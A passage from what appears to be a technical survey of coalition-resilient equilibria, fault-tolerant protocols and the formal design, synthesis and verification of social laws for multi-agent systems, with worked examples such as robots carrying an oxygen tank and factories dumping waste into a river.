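To rule out pairs that profit by switching together, as in the first of Halpern's two games, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, require a k-resilient equilibrium σ to satisfy

u_i(σ_C, σ_−C) ≥ u_i(τ_C, σ_−C)

for every coalition C of at most k players, every alternative plan τ_C and every member i. The left side is what member i gets if the coalition sticks to its part of σ, and the right side is what i gets if the coalition switches to τ_C while everyone else continues as before.

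Like Brenguier's test, this counts a deviation as successful even if only one member gains. Besides payments between colluders, Abraham and colleagues have in mind threats, and networks in which one participant has hijacked several machines and makes all the decisions for the "coalition".

They show that such equilibria exist for a problem called secret sharing. A dealer splits a secret, such as an encryption key, into n shares. Any m players can reconstruct it by combining their shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Each player wants to learn the secret but might prefer not to help the others learn it. If everyone is supposed to send their shares once, a player can receive the others' shares and withhold its own.

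Abraham and colleagues solve this by making players unsure whether a round counts. A trusted mediator takes the original shares and sends out new ones in every round. With probability α these encode the real secret, and otherwise they encode a dummy. Players can tell the difference only after exchanging shares. If anyone holds back a share, the others stop for good, so a player who cheats may learn the secret alone if the round is real but will never learn it if the round is a dummy.

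Suppose learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 2, learning it alone is worth 5, and not learning it is worth 0. Cheating then has an expected value of at most 5α, so it does not pay if α is 0.4 or less. At 0.4, the players need 2.5 rounds on average. The general condition, where m_i is the most that player i could get, is

α ≤ (u_i(everyone learns) − u_i(nobody learns)) / (m_i − u_i(nobody learns))

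for every player i. The equilibrium withstands coalitions of any size below m, since the members cannot reconstruct the secret from their own shares. Abraham and colleagues then show how the players can replace the mediator with messages among themselves.

The designer has to know something about the players' payoffs to choose α. Abraham and colleagues have a protocol that works without this knowledge if the coalitions contain fewer than about a third of the players and no player prefers not to learn the secret.

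### When one player fails for no reason

In Halpern's bargaining game, staying is resilient to coalitions of any size but is not 1-immune, because a single departure reduces the payoff of those who stay from 2 to 0.

The practical danger depends on how often players leave by mistake. Suppose each of the n players does so with probability q, independently of the others. A player who stays has an expected payoff of 2(1 − q)^(n−1), while one who leaves is certain to get 1. Staying is therefore better if q is below about 7.4% with ten players, or about 0.7% with a hundred. So a rule set that works well in a small trial could collapse in a larger system even if the participants are just as reliable.

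Immunity does not depend on such probabilities, but it is hard to achieve. Proofs about the Lightning payment network use a weaker version, in which honest players may receive less than they expected but must not lose money.

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) allows up to k faulty players to behave in any way, without the designer or the other players knowing who they are. In Eliaz's equilibrium, each non-faulty player's strategy is a best response to those of the other non-faulty players, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. This preserves the incentive to follow the rules, but faults may still lower the non-faulty players' payoffs, which immunity would prevent.

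Eliaz also proves that such rules exist if there are at least three players, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the way of choosing outcomes meets two conditions. First, if nearly all players prefer the same outcome, it must be chosen, so no single player has a veto. Second, the choice must satisfy k-monotonicity, which limits how the chosen outcome may change when preferences change. With ten players, up to three can be faulty.

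### A backup service with selfish members

Aiyer and colleagues designed BAR-B, a cooperative backup service, to withstand both selfish and faulty members. It is named after their Byzantine-altruistic-rational (BAR) model, in which Byzantine members are faulty, rational members are selfish, and altruistic members follow the protocol even against their own interest. BAR-B tolerates any number of rational members, so it does not rely on altruistic ones.

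A member could benefit by storing its own backups on other members' disks while secretly deleting theirs. To deter this, each member that accepts data signs a receipt, which the owner can later use to demand the data back. The members jointly run a replicated record of requests and replies. If a member does not answer a valid request, the others can use this record as evidence to expel it, and it then loses access to its own backups. A member that sends a false reply runs the same risk, because the signed messages prove the contradiction.

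Such a threat influences rational members only if they still expect the service to work when others are faulty. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members judge each strategy by the worst that Byzantine members could do. Eliaz's requirement is stricter because following the rules must be the best response to every possible fault. If a broken machine gives away storage, a member might profit from exploiting it, which would violate Eliaz's condition, but a member who expects the worst would not plan on getting free storage.

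The prototype handled about 15 requests a second through the shared record and could back up 100 megabytes in under four minutes, so even with the protection it was fast enough for backups in 2005.

### Automating the equilibrium check

Aiyer and colleagues proved their incentive results by hand. In 2008 a group that included Alvisi, one of the designers of BAR-B, published a model checker for equilibria in systems whose machines have different owners, known as MAD ("multiple administrative domains") systems. It covered agents who deviate alone. *Model Checking Coalition Nash Equilibria in MAD Distributed Systems* (Mari, Melatti and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to coalitions.

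The user supplies a finite model of what agents can do and earn, a proposed protocol for each agent, and three numbers: the maximum coalition size q, the maximum number of Byzantine agents f, and a threshold ε. The program returns PASS if no coalition of up to q agents can gain more than ε by deviating from the protocol while up to f others are Byzantine, and FAIL otherwise. The threshold is useful because an agent's owner is unlikely to rewrite its software for a fraction of a cent.

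Even small systems involve many cases. A system of eight agents, with a coalition of one or two and at most one Byzantine agent outside it, has 260 possible role assignments. For each, the checker has to compare the protocol with every alternative plan. A table of every combination of the agents' plans would be too large to build. An agent that chooses between two actions in each of 12 situations has 2^12, or 4,096, possible plans, so six such agents have about 4.7 × 10^21 combinations.

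Mari and colleagues verified systems whose tables would have had more than 5 × 10^21 entries. Their checker works on the model's states and transitions, so they did not need to construct the tables. They also compared two ways of handling coalitions in NuSMV, an existing model checker. Checking each coalition separately was faster than representing all of them in one compressed structure, although compression is a standard way to control the number of states.

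Mari and colleagues say they could handle systems of "moderate size". A dormitory of 500 has 124,750 possible pairs of colluders, before accounting for faulty machines, so a service of that size still needs a general proof or an argument that reduces the large system to a small one.

### Fair exchange between untrustworthy partners

All of these equilibrium checks require information about what agents want. *On Defendability of Security Properties* (Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor, 2014) examines what can still be checked when the designer has none. Its example is a simple contract-signing protocol in which Alice sends Bob her signature and he then sends his. Either can stop at any time, so Bob can keep Alice's signature without giving his own.

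A protocol is correct for every possible set of preferences only if it is correct in every possible run. This has been proved for Nash equilibrium and for any other notion of rationality that does not depend on how the strategies are labelled. An incentive argument can therefore improve on a worst-case proof only if the designer assumes something about at least one participant's preferences.

Jamroga and colleagues suggest naming a set of defenders, who prefer every outcome that meets the protocol's objective to every outcome that does not. But even if everyone is a defender, an equilibrium may miss the objective. Suppose two people benefit from a contract only if both sign it. If neither plans to sign, neither would gain by signing alone, so not signing is an equilibrium, although both would rather have the contract. Excluding equilibria that are worse for everyone than some other equilibrium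 solves this case.

Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, assume that each agent's priority is to avoid being wronged, for instance by sending something and receiving nothing in return. As long as it is not wronged, an agent may harm others even if it gains nothing. A protocol is safe if no alliance can wrong an outsider without also wronging one of its own members. Brice and colleagues show that this condition corresponds to a strong secure equilibrium, which protects against both coalitions and harm done out of spite.

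Fair exchange usually has a stricter requirement, that either both sides receive what they were promised or neither does, even if one side behaves irrationally. Protocols generally cannot guarantee this without a trusted third party, such as an escrow service. Brice and colleagues consider three people, Alice, Bob and Charlie, who want to exchange items forever and have no such service. The three take turns as intermediary, so when Alice and Bob trade, Charlie collects both items before passing them on. If anyone cheats, the victim stops trading with everyone involved.

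Charlie could help Alice cheat Bob by giving her Bob's item and sending nothing back. Alice would come out ahead, but Charlie would lose all future trade with Bob and get nothing for it, so a rational Charlie would refuse. This argument seems to require that Bob has only one item in transit at a time. If Bob also had an item on its way to Charlie through Alice, Alice and Charlie could each keep one of Bob's items, and neither of them would be wronged. The argument also depends on the traders not knowing when trading will end, since nobody loses future trade by cheating in the last exchange.

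For a formal check, Brice and colleagues specify the agents, the behaviours open to each, the outcomes in which each is wronged, and the outcomes that count as correct. The communication network can be one of the agents. No outcome wrongs it, so it can help any cheat by delaying messages, although in their model every message eventually arrives. An outside attacker can be modelled as an agent in the same way.

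On finite models, algorithms can decide whether a given protocol is safe and whether any safe protocol exists. The hardest of these problems takes exponential time to solve in the worst case, but more general methods for reasoning about sets of executions often involve problems that no algorithm can solve.

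## Two robots and an oxygen tank: logics in which the rules can change

A traditional social law stays the same while the system runs, and it can only take actions away. In real systems, agents can also gain abilities, as when a robot gets a software update or a regulator repeals a ban, and a property proved earlier may then no longer hold. Several recent logics have operators for such changes, so a designer can check a change before making it.

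In *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda around this idea. They want to verify that a program still works after an upgrade and to repair systems automatically until they meet their safety requirements. They plan to extend Strategy Logic, a relative of ATL whose formulas can refer to individual strategies, with ideas from dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how new information changes what agents know.

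### Granting and revoking actions

In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin and colleagues describe two robots that carry an oxygen tank to Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The salon, Bob's room and a balcony form a circle, and the tank starts in the salon. It is so heavy that it moves only if both robots go in the same direction. Robot r₁ can go left or right, but r₂ cannot turn and can only go left.

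| State | Facts | Both go left | Both go right | They go different ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | none | balcony | Bob's room | salon |
| Bob's room | atBob | salon | balcony | Bob's room |
| Balcony | warm | Bob's room | salon | balcony |

At first, the robots cannot both go right. The model still includes the transitions in the "both go right" column but marks them as disabled, so the designer has to specify in advance what would happen if r₂ learned to go right.

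The robots can already get the tank to Bob by going left twice, but that route crosses the balcony, and oxygen tanks should be kept away from heat. The designer wants a shorter route and a guarantee that the robots use it.

ATL with dynamic actions (ATL-D) adds three constructions to ATL:

- [φ : α → A]⁺ψ: if the designer grants action α to the agents in group A, in every state where φ is true, then ψ holds.
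- [φ : α → A]⁻ψ: the same for revoking the action.
- has(a, α): agent a currently has action α.

The condition φ can be any formula of the logic, so a designer could revoke an action in just those states where some coalition can cause an accident.

The first change gives r₂ the action "right" everywhere (⊤ is true in every state):

[⊤ : right → {r₂}]⁺ ⟨⟨r₁, r₂⟩⟩○atBob

This formula is true in all three states. From the salon, both robots go right, and from the balcony, both go left. If the tank is already with Bob, they keep it there by pulling in different directions.

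The robots could still choose to go left from the salon, so the designer also revokes "left" from r₁ everywhere except in Bob's room:

[⊤ : right → {r₂}]⁺ [¬atBob : left → {r₁}]⁻ ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩(atBob R ¬warm)

The operator R stands for "releases". Whatever the robots do, the tank must stay out of the warm area until it has been in Bob's room. Reaching that room releases the robots from the requirement. This is easy to check by hand. In the salon, r₁ can only go right. If r₂ also goes right, the tank arrives in Bob's room, and if r₂ goes left, the tank stays where it is.

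This formula does not require the tank to arrive, because r₂ can pull left forever. Without the grant, the formula would still be true, since r₁ could only go right and r₂ only left, and the tank would never leave the salon. The law that stopped all trains had the same flaw. Delivery needs a separate condition. Revoking "left" from both robots outside Bob's room satisfies this condition, because their only remaining joint action in the salon takes the tank straight to Bob.

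The stricter rule also prevents the tank from reaching the balcony first when only one robot disobeys, because the tank moves left only if both robots do. If the ban covers only r₁, safety depends on r₁ alone. Under either rule, a single robot that keeps trying to go left can hold up the delivery. Each update specifies which agents it affects, so the designer can test such cases by leaving the suspected rule-breaker out of the group.

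The order of the changes can matter, because in ATL-D a revocation that would leave an agent with no actions has no effect on that agent. Suppose the designer revokes "left" from both robots and then grants "right" to r₂. At the time of the revocation, "left" is r₂'s only action, so r₂ keeps it and can go either left or right after the grant. A careful designer would check has(r₂, left) afterwards to see whether the revocation worked.

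### What the new operators add

The older social laws are special cases of revocation. The 2007 definition by van der Hoek and colleagues lists the states in which an agent may not take an action, whereas ATL-D uses formulas to pick out states. A list can therefore treat two states differently even if no formula distinguishes them, which an ATL-D update can't do. This difference disappears if each state has its own label, and a law is then effective exactly when the matching revocation makes the law's objective hold forever.

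Neither ATL nor revocation can express the effect of granting an agent a new action. The proof uses two models, each with one agent. The first has a single state, where p is true, and both of the agent's actions lead back to it. In the second, the agent is also stuck in a state where p is true, but an action it does not have would lead to a state where p is false. Before the grant, the agent can achieve the same things in both models, so every ATL formula has the same truth value in both starting states. After the designer grants the missing action, only the agent in the second model can make p false. An ordinary ATL check of the current system therefore cannot determine what an agent could do with a new action.

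Model checking for ATL-D is P-complete, so it takes polynomial time, as it does for ATL. The algorithm finds the states where an update's condition is true, edits the available actions there, and checks the rest of the formula on the edited model. The number of edited models is at most the length of the formula.

Finding a suitable change is harder. In the bounded update existence problem, the designer sets a limit n and asks whether any sequence of at most n updates makes the goal true. The limit represents how much change to the system the owner will accept. The problem is NP-complete, even if the designer can only grant actions or can only revoke them.

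### Robots that do not know where they are

In the epistemic version of the logic, robots may be unsure of the current state. Robot r₂ has a temperature sensor, so it recognises the balcony but cannot distinguish the salon from Bob's room. Robot r₁ measures the Wi-Fi signal, which is strong only in Bob's room, so it cannot distinguish the salon from the balcony. A robot's strategy must now prescribe the same action in all states that look the same to that robot.

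Agents always know which actions they have, so if r₂ gains an action only under some condition, it learns whether the condition is true. The designer can also tell other agents whether it is true. An update now has the form φ : α → A, B, where the agents in A gain or lose the action α, and every agent in A or B learns whether φ is true.

Suppose the tank is in the salon and the robots want to get it to Bob in one step.

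| Where r₂ gains "right" | What the robots learn | Can they be sure of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Nothing, since the condition is always true | No |
| Everywhere except in Bob's room | r₂ learns that it is in the salon, but r₁ still cannot rule out the balcony | No |
| Only in the salon, with r₁ informed | Both learn that they are in the salon | Yes |

The last grant gives r₂ the fewest new options and is the only one that works, because the robots mainly lack information. Even before the update, each robot knows that the two of them cannot reach Bob in one step but could after this change, so either could request it from the administrator. The same mechanism could also leak information. A guard who loses a permission whenever a safe is open learns when it is open.

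Model checking for this version is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems if it has an oracle that instantly solves NP problems. The logic without updates has the same complexity, so the updates themselves add little difficulty. Nobody has yet settled how hard it is to find a suitable update when agents have incomplete information.

### Rebuilding the model and combining laws

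A designer may want to change the environment as well as the agents' permissions, for example by opening a new door. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Logic for ATL Model Building for this purpose. Its updates change which facts are true in a state, redirect transitions, and add new states.

These edits can represent a fine, as in one of the paper's examples. One way is to add a copy of the state that a forbidden move leads to, mark the copy with the fact "fined", and redirect the move to it. The agent can still break the rule, and formulas can distinguish what it can achieve with and without a fine. Model checking is again P-complete, and finding an update within a size limit is NP-complete. However, this logic cannot change an agent's set of actions, and it assumes that agents always know the current state.

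Galimullin and Kuijer's laws state the conditions under which an action is legal, and the designer can combine them. The sum N₁ + N₂ allows an action if either law does, and the product N₁ × N₂ allows it if both do. The composition N₁ ∘ N₂ first applies N₁ and then evaluates the conditions of N₂ in the resulting system.

The two trains show why the last distinction matters. Suppose N₁ forbids trains to linger in the tunnel, and N₂ allows a waiting eastbound train to enter only if the westbound train is certain to be out of the tunnel at the next step. Suppose also that the westbound train is in the tunnel. Under the product, N₂'s condition refers to the original system, where the westbound train might stay, so the eastbound train has to wait. Under the composition, N₁ requires the westbound train to leave, so the eastbound train may enter at the same moment. The composition uses the tunnel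 more efficiently, but the eastbound train's safety then depends on the westbound train obeying N₁.

Galimullin and Kuijer's synthesis problem can ask for several laws at once, each with its own goal, such as one for normal traffic and one for emergencies. It is still NP-complete. The proof has to limit the length of the laws, because a legal condition can be a formula of any length, and a computer can verify a proposed law quickly only if the law is short. Galimullin and Kuijer show that whenever some formula can tell two states apart, a formula of polynomial size can too, which keeps the laws short enough.

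### Rules with memory

A limit on the number of support requests per day depends on how many have already been made, and the state of the environment may not record this. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules their own memory. Its dynamic norms are Mealy machines, which have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the norm's internal state and the state of the environment together determine which actions are illegal for which agents and what the norm's next internal state will be.

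In one example, agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or make a request. A request leads to work at the next step, and waiting leads to rest. The designer wants two moments of rest after every moment of work. A law without memory cannot treat the first moment of rest differently from later ones, so it would have to ban requests during all rest as well as during work. Agent 2 could then make only one request, at the very start. A law that counts moments of rest can allow a new request after the second.

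The rule in the paper has three internal states and, under the paper's definitions, reacts one step late. When work first becomes true, the rule is still in its starting state, which permits everything, so agent 2 can immediately ask again and agent 1 gets no rest. Banning requests in the starting state whenever work is true solves the problem, and two internal states are then enough.

To find such rules automatically, Alechina and colleagues add an imaginary player whose moves are sets of bans. A suitable rule exists if and only if this player has a strategy that makes the objective true, and the strategy can be converted into the rule. The objectives are formulas of ATL*, which extends ATL by letting the designer combine temporal operators freely.

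The time synthesis takes depends on the kind of objective. If the designer wants some agents to have an ability, such as each ambulance being able to park in its own bay, synthesis takes at most doubly exponential time. Model checking for ATL* is already that hard in the worst case. If the designer wants to deny a group an ability, such as preventing juvenile delinquents from organising a road race, the bound is triply exponential, or doubly exponential if the group includes every agent. To illustrate triply exponential growth, 2^(2^(2^n)) is 65,536 at n = 2 and about 10^77 at n = 3.

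A general speed limit of 20 mph would prevent the road race but also slow down ambulances, while a ban that applies only to the delinquents would not slow ambulances. To keep a new rule from breaking an old objective, the designer can include the old objective in the formula for the new objective. Alechina and colleagues also consider which existing rules to repeal to meet a new objective. With k rules there are 2^k combinations to check, or about a million for 20 rules.

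These methods need a model of everything the agents can do. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, start instead from records of past behaviour, each marked as good or bad. They look for a rule that every bad record violates and every good record obeys. The rule bans or requires something from when a condition becomes true until a deadline. For example, a traffic authority cannot usefully prohibit collisions, since drivers do not directly control whether they collide, but the records may show that collisions follow high speeds. Finding such a rule is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest revision of an existing rule that fits the records.

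A rule that fits past records may still fail later, especially since agents are likely to behave differently once it is in force. So this method can suggest a rule, but a designer who wants a guarantee has to verify it against a model.

### Banning as little as possible

Many laws may achieve the same objective, and some restrict agents more than necessary. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives an example with three factories, a, b and c. Each has to dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day.

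| What the law bans | Can the fish die if everyone obeys? | Who is responsible if they die? |
|---|---|---|
| Every day but one for each factory, with a different day for each (six bans) | No | A rule-breaker |
| Day 1 for a, day 2 for b, day 3 for c | No | A rule-breaker |
| Day 1 for a, day 2 for b | Yes, on day 3 | A rule-breaker on days 1 and 2, c on day 3 |
| Day 1 for a | Yes, on days 2 and 3 | a on day 1, b and c on days 2 and 3 |
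| Nothing | Yes, on any day | Nobody |

In the third row, c can obey the law and still be responsible, because it could legally have dumped on day 1 or 2, which would have saved the fish whatever the others legally did. Shi and Naumov call a law gap-free if somebody is responsible for every bad outcome, either for breaking the law or for failing to take a safe action like this. The single ban in the fourth row is enough to make the law gap-free. It leaves the factories more room to negotiate, but all three can obey it and still kill the fish. The threat of blame might prevent this, but the model can't show whether it would, because it contains no incentives.

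To find small laws, Shi and Naumov treat each action as a point and each bad outcome as the set of actions that produce it. A law prevents all bad outcomes if and only if it bans at least one action from each set. Mathematicians call such a selection a vertex cover of a hypergraph. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, but fast algorithms can find one at most k times as large, where k is the number of agents.

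That guarantee can be very weak. The smallest law that always protects the fish has three bans. With three agents, the guarantee allows nine, enough to ban every factory from dumping on every day. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below k by any fixed amount, unless P = NP. This limit assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are to approximate. For gap-free laws, the same approach gives a factor of k, and the proven limit is k − 1.

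In Shi and Naumov's formal model, a ban on an action applies to everyone who has that action. This treats agents equally but can be too restrictive. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and the designer wants them to choose differently. The only equal law that prevents a match bans both heads and tails for both agents, which leaves them no permitted action. A workable law has to treat the agents differently, much as traffic lights stop one road while the other has green.

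### Paying agents to accept a law

Counting bans makes sense only if they are all about equally burdensome. Shi and Naumov note that their method can also handle bans with different weights, but often only the agents know how much a ban burdens them, and an agent that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate.

In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) let the designer buy restrictions in an auction. The designer assigns a value to each ATL formula it wants to be true. Each agent reports its cost per banned action, and the mechanism selects a law and the payments. The designer knows the probability distribution of each agent's cost but not the true cost.

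For each possible law, the mechanism adds up the values of the formulas that the law makes true and subtracts a "virtual cost" for every ban. An agent that reports x has a virtual cost of

λ(x) = x + F(x)/f(x)

per ban, where F(x) is the probability that its cost is at most x and f is the density of the distribution. The mechanism then chooses the law with the highest total. The extra term accounts for the higher payments that the designer must make so that agents have no reason to exaggerate.

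Suppose a robot's owner has a cost x per ban, with all values between 0 and 10 equally likely, so the virtual cost per ban is 2x. A law with two bans on the robot is worth 12 to the designer, a law with one ban is worth 8, and no law is worth 0. If the owner reports a cost of 1, two bans score 12 − 4 = 8 and one ban scores 8 − 2 = 6, so the mechanism chooses two. It would choose one ban for a report between 2 and 4, and none for a report above 4. The payment is the sum of these two thresholds, 2 + 4 = 6.

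An owner whose true cost is 1 gains 6 − 2 = 4 by reporting it honestly. Reporting 3 would lead to one ban and a payment of 4, for a gain of only 3. Wu and colleagues prove in general that honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report, and that no honest agent loses by taking part. They also prove that the mechanism maximises the designer's expected profit among all mechanisms with equilibria in which agents report honestly and expect no loss.

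The law that maximizes the designer's profit can be worse overall. If the owner's true cost is 3 per ban, two bans would create a total benefit of 12 − 6 = 6, compared with 8 − 3 = 5 for one ban. But the mechanism chooses one ban, because one ban scores 2 and two bans score 0.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as self-enforcing, since agents are better off accepting the law and the payment than having neither. But an agent might do even better by taking the payment and breaking the law. The model rules this out because the selected law deletes the banned actions, but in practice the designer would have to block them or be able to withhold payment. The model also assumes that every ban on a given agent costs it the same, even if one action is essential to its work and another is almost useless.

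Choosing the best law is FP^NP-complete, which means roughly that it requires a polynomial number of answers to NP questions. Wu and colleagues translate the problem into an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers, so designers can apply the solvers industry already uses for large planning problems.

### What the logics can express

| Approach | Compliance | Payoffs | Probability | Knowledge |
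|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL with dynamic actions | Revoked actions disappear, but the designer can exempt named agents | No | No | In the epistemic version |
| Logic for ATL Model Building | Violations can remain possible and lead to "fined" states | Only as facts such as "fined" | No | No |
| Laws with ATL conditions | Everyone obeys | No | No | No |
| Dynamic norms | Everyone obeys | No | No | No |
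| Gap-free laws | Agents may break the law, and somebody is always responsible | No | No | No |
| Auction for laws | Bought bans take effect | Costs and payments | Only for agents' costs | Only agents' private knowledge of their costs |

ATL-D can establish that r₂ is able to hold up the delivery, but not whether it would choose to, because the logic does not represent preferences. It does not represent probabilities either, so if a robot's wheels slip once in a hundred moves, the designer has to model them either as never slipping or as able to slip every time. The first choice may leave out a real danger, and the second may make every useful guarantee fail.

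Software support is also uneven. Existing model checkers for ATL and its epistemic version include MCMAS (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2017), STV (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) and VITAMIN (Ferrando and Malvone, 2025). They work on fixed models, and *Changing the Rules of the Game* leaves building synthesis into MCMAS or STV for future work. A designer who already has a change in mind can edit the model by hand and run one of these tools on it, since an updated model is an ordinary concurrent game structure. For the oxygen tank, that means editing a few entries in a three-row table. Searching for a good change among all the possible ones would still require new software.

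## Robots crossing a grid: testing a law when each agent plans alone

Planning is much easier for a robot that can ignore the others. Four robots with five possible actions each have 625 joint actions at every step, but a robot that plans as if it were alone considers only its own five. A traffic law can make planning alone safe if it stops the robots' separately chosen routes from interfering with each other.

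*Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) gives a way to test whether a law is robust, meaning that every legal plan that would work for an agent alone also works alongside the other agents' plans. An agent can then pick any of these plans. This is stricter than Shoham and Tennenholtz's condition for a useful law, which requires only that each agent have at least one plan that is certain to succeed. Robustness here concerns which legal plans agents choose and when they carry them out, whereas the k-robustness of Ågotnes and colleagues concerns how many agents obey the law.

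### Plans made alone, carried out together

STRIPS is a standard notation for planning problems. A state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and it makes some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal. Every agent has its own actions and goal, and it must be able to reach that goal without help.

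Each agent fixes its plan in advance. A scheduler then decides who acts next, and the test allows for the worst possible order. Even two plans of ten actions each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Karpas and colleagues define two kinds of robustness:

- Rational robustness: all agents reach their goals, whichever plans they choose and whatever the order. "Rational" means only that each agent follows some plan that leads to its own goal. The plan may contain pointless detours.
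- Adversarial robustness: each agent reaches its goal even if the others abandon their own goals and use any legal actions to obstruct it.

A program that checks rational robustness can also check adversarial robustness. For each agent in turn, the designer merges all the others into one imaginary agent whose goal is already true. Any legal behaviour, including pure obstruction, then counts as a successful plan for the imaginary agent.

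If an agent reaches an action whose precondition is false, its plan fails, as when a robot drives into an occupied cell. To prevent this, a law can mark a precondition as "waitfor", which makes the agent wait until the condition is true. This makes sense only for conditions that the agent can sense and that another agent can bring about. Waiting can cause deadlock, in which every agent either has finished or is waiting for something that will never happen.

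Karpas and colleagues show how a designer might use the test on a junction where four cars, one from each direction, want to drive straight across.

| Law | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| None | Collision |
| Wait until the next location is clear | Deadlock, with four cars inside the junction blocking each other in a circle |
| Also yield to a car on the right | Deadlock, with four cars at the entrances each waiting for the next |
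| Only cars from the north and south yield, and no car enters while its way is blocked | Robust |

Each check took a fraction of a second.

### Planning for a failure

The check uses an ordinary planning program, which looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In the problem it is given, the goal is for the agents' plans to go wrong. Any solution is then a counterexample to the law, and if no solution exists, the law is robust.

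*Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this on a grid with two columns and three rows. A red robot starts at the top right and must reach the middle-left cell. A blue robot starts at the bottom left and must reach the middle-right cell.

The translated problem contains one copy of the grid where only red moves, one where only blue moves, and a shared copy where both move. With n agents there are n + 1 copies. Each action comes in several versions. The success version changes both the agent's own copy and the shared copy. The failure version is available only if the action is possible in the agent's own copy but impossible in the shared one. Another version represents waiting. The planning program has to find a plan that brings each robot to its goal in its own copy but produces a collision, a deadlock or a missed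 goal in the shared copy. The separate copies exclude uninteresting failures, such as a robot whose own plan takes it to the wrong place.

Without a law, one solution to the translated problem is for blue to move to the middle left and then the middle right, after which red tries to move down into the cell blue occupies. Red's plan was sensible because that cell is empty in red's own copy of the grid. If the law makes robots wait for occupied cells to clear, the same plans end in deadlock, because blue has reached its goal and will never leave. If the law also allows only counter-clockwise moves, red goes along the top and down, blue goes along the bottom and up, and they share no cell. The translated problem then has no solution, which proves the law robust.

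This proof depends on where the robots start. In each robot's own copy, the other robot stays parked in its starting cell, so neither robot can plan an extra lap. If the starting cells were clear, blue could plan a needless lap before stopping at its goal. That would still count as a plan, and blue could get permanently stuck behind red, which would be parked at the middle left.

### Finding failures and proving there are none

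Karpas and colleagues tried the method on 66 problems adapted from a planning competition, including moving blocks, delivering packages and flying passengers between cities. None of the problems had a law designed to prevent interference. The program found a failure in 63 of them within five minutes, mostly in under a second.

Proving that a law works is harder than finding a failure, since the program has to rule out failure in every combination of plans and timings. In tests by Tuisov and colleagues, the program typically took about 15 seconds to find a failure in the air-travel problems without a law. When a law assigned each passenger to one aircraft, the proofs typically took about 273 seconds, and the program finished only ten of them within its half-hour limit per problem.

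The gap is wider when actions take time. In *Automated Verification of Social Laws for Continuous Time Multi-Robot Systems*, Nir and Karpas (2019) let agents act simultaneously and give each action a duration. An action can have conditions that must hold when it starts, while it lasts, or when it ends. For example, a car driving through a junction needs the crossing road to stay empty the whole time.

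One test used two real robots that clean squares on a floor. The program took less than three seconds to find that one robot could try to enter an occupied square. After a waiting rule was added, the program took less than a second to find a deadlock in which each robot waits for the other's square. The next law gave each robot its own territory. The program could not prove this law in 30 minutes, although it looks obviously safe. Of all the laws believed to be robust, the program proved only one, for a junction with four cars, and that took less than a second.

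Their example with two thirsty agents and one cup shows why the quick failures are still valuable. With no law, both agents grab the cup at once. If each waits until the cup is on the table, the first agent may never put it back. Nir and Karpas therefore made returning the cup part of each agent's goal, but to their surprise this was not enough. The first agent can drink, refill the cup and return it full, and the second agent's attempt to fill it then fails. The final law requires agents to return the cup empty. The program found no failure in half an hour, but it could not prove that none exists, possibly because agents can fill and empty the cup forever, which allows infinitely long plans. This result is encouraging, but a designer should not report it as a proof.

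### Fuel, changes of plan and automatic laws

Fuel and money are awkward to describe using only true-or-false facts. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas extended the check to numeric quantities in *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* (2023). Tuisov and colleagues' method handles both true-or-false and numeric problems, as long as actions are instantaneous and a computer can efficiently work out when a precondition is false.

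Real robots also change their plans when something gets in the way. Tuisov and Karpas (2020), in *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents*, check laws for agents that replan during execution. Such agents can enter a livelock, in which they keep acting but make no progress because each replans in the same way in response to the other, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step aside in the same direction. The check does not need to track each agent's current plan, which would make the problem much larger.

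A designer can also have a program search for the law. The program in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) starts with no bans, runs the robustness check, and adds one ban at a time until the check succeeds. With 800 actions there are 2^800 possible sets of bans, but the counterexamples narrow the search. If a sequence of 30 actions leads to a failure, every robust law has to ban at least one of those 30, because otherwise the agents could still carry out the sequence, so the program can ignore the other 770 actions at that step. It can also discard any law that stops an agent from reaching its goal, along with all stricter laws.

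Nir and colleagues tried eight versions of this search on 91 problems. Together, the versions settled 22, finding a robust law for 18 and proving that none exists for the other four. Some laws restricted the agents far more than others. For one air-travel problem, a search that tries the smallest laws first found a law with four bans, while a search that keeps adding bans to the same law returned one with 48. These laws consist only of bans, so the program could not find a rule such as "wait until the cell is clear".

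### How much of its reward an agent keeps

In all these tests, an agent either reaches its goal or does not. If a wheel slips once in a hundred moves, hardly any traffic law can guarantee success, but some laws are still clearly better than others. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no result with a number, α, the share of an agent's solo reward that it is guaranteed to keep when the others are active too.

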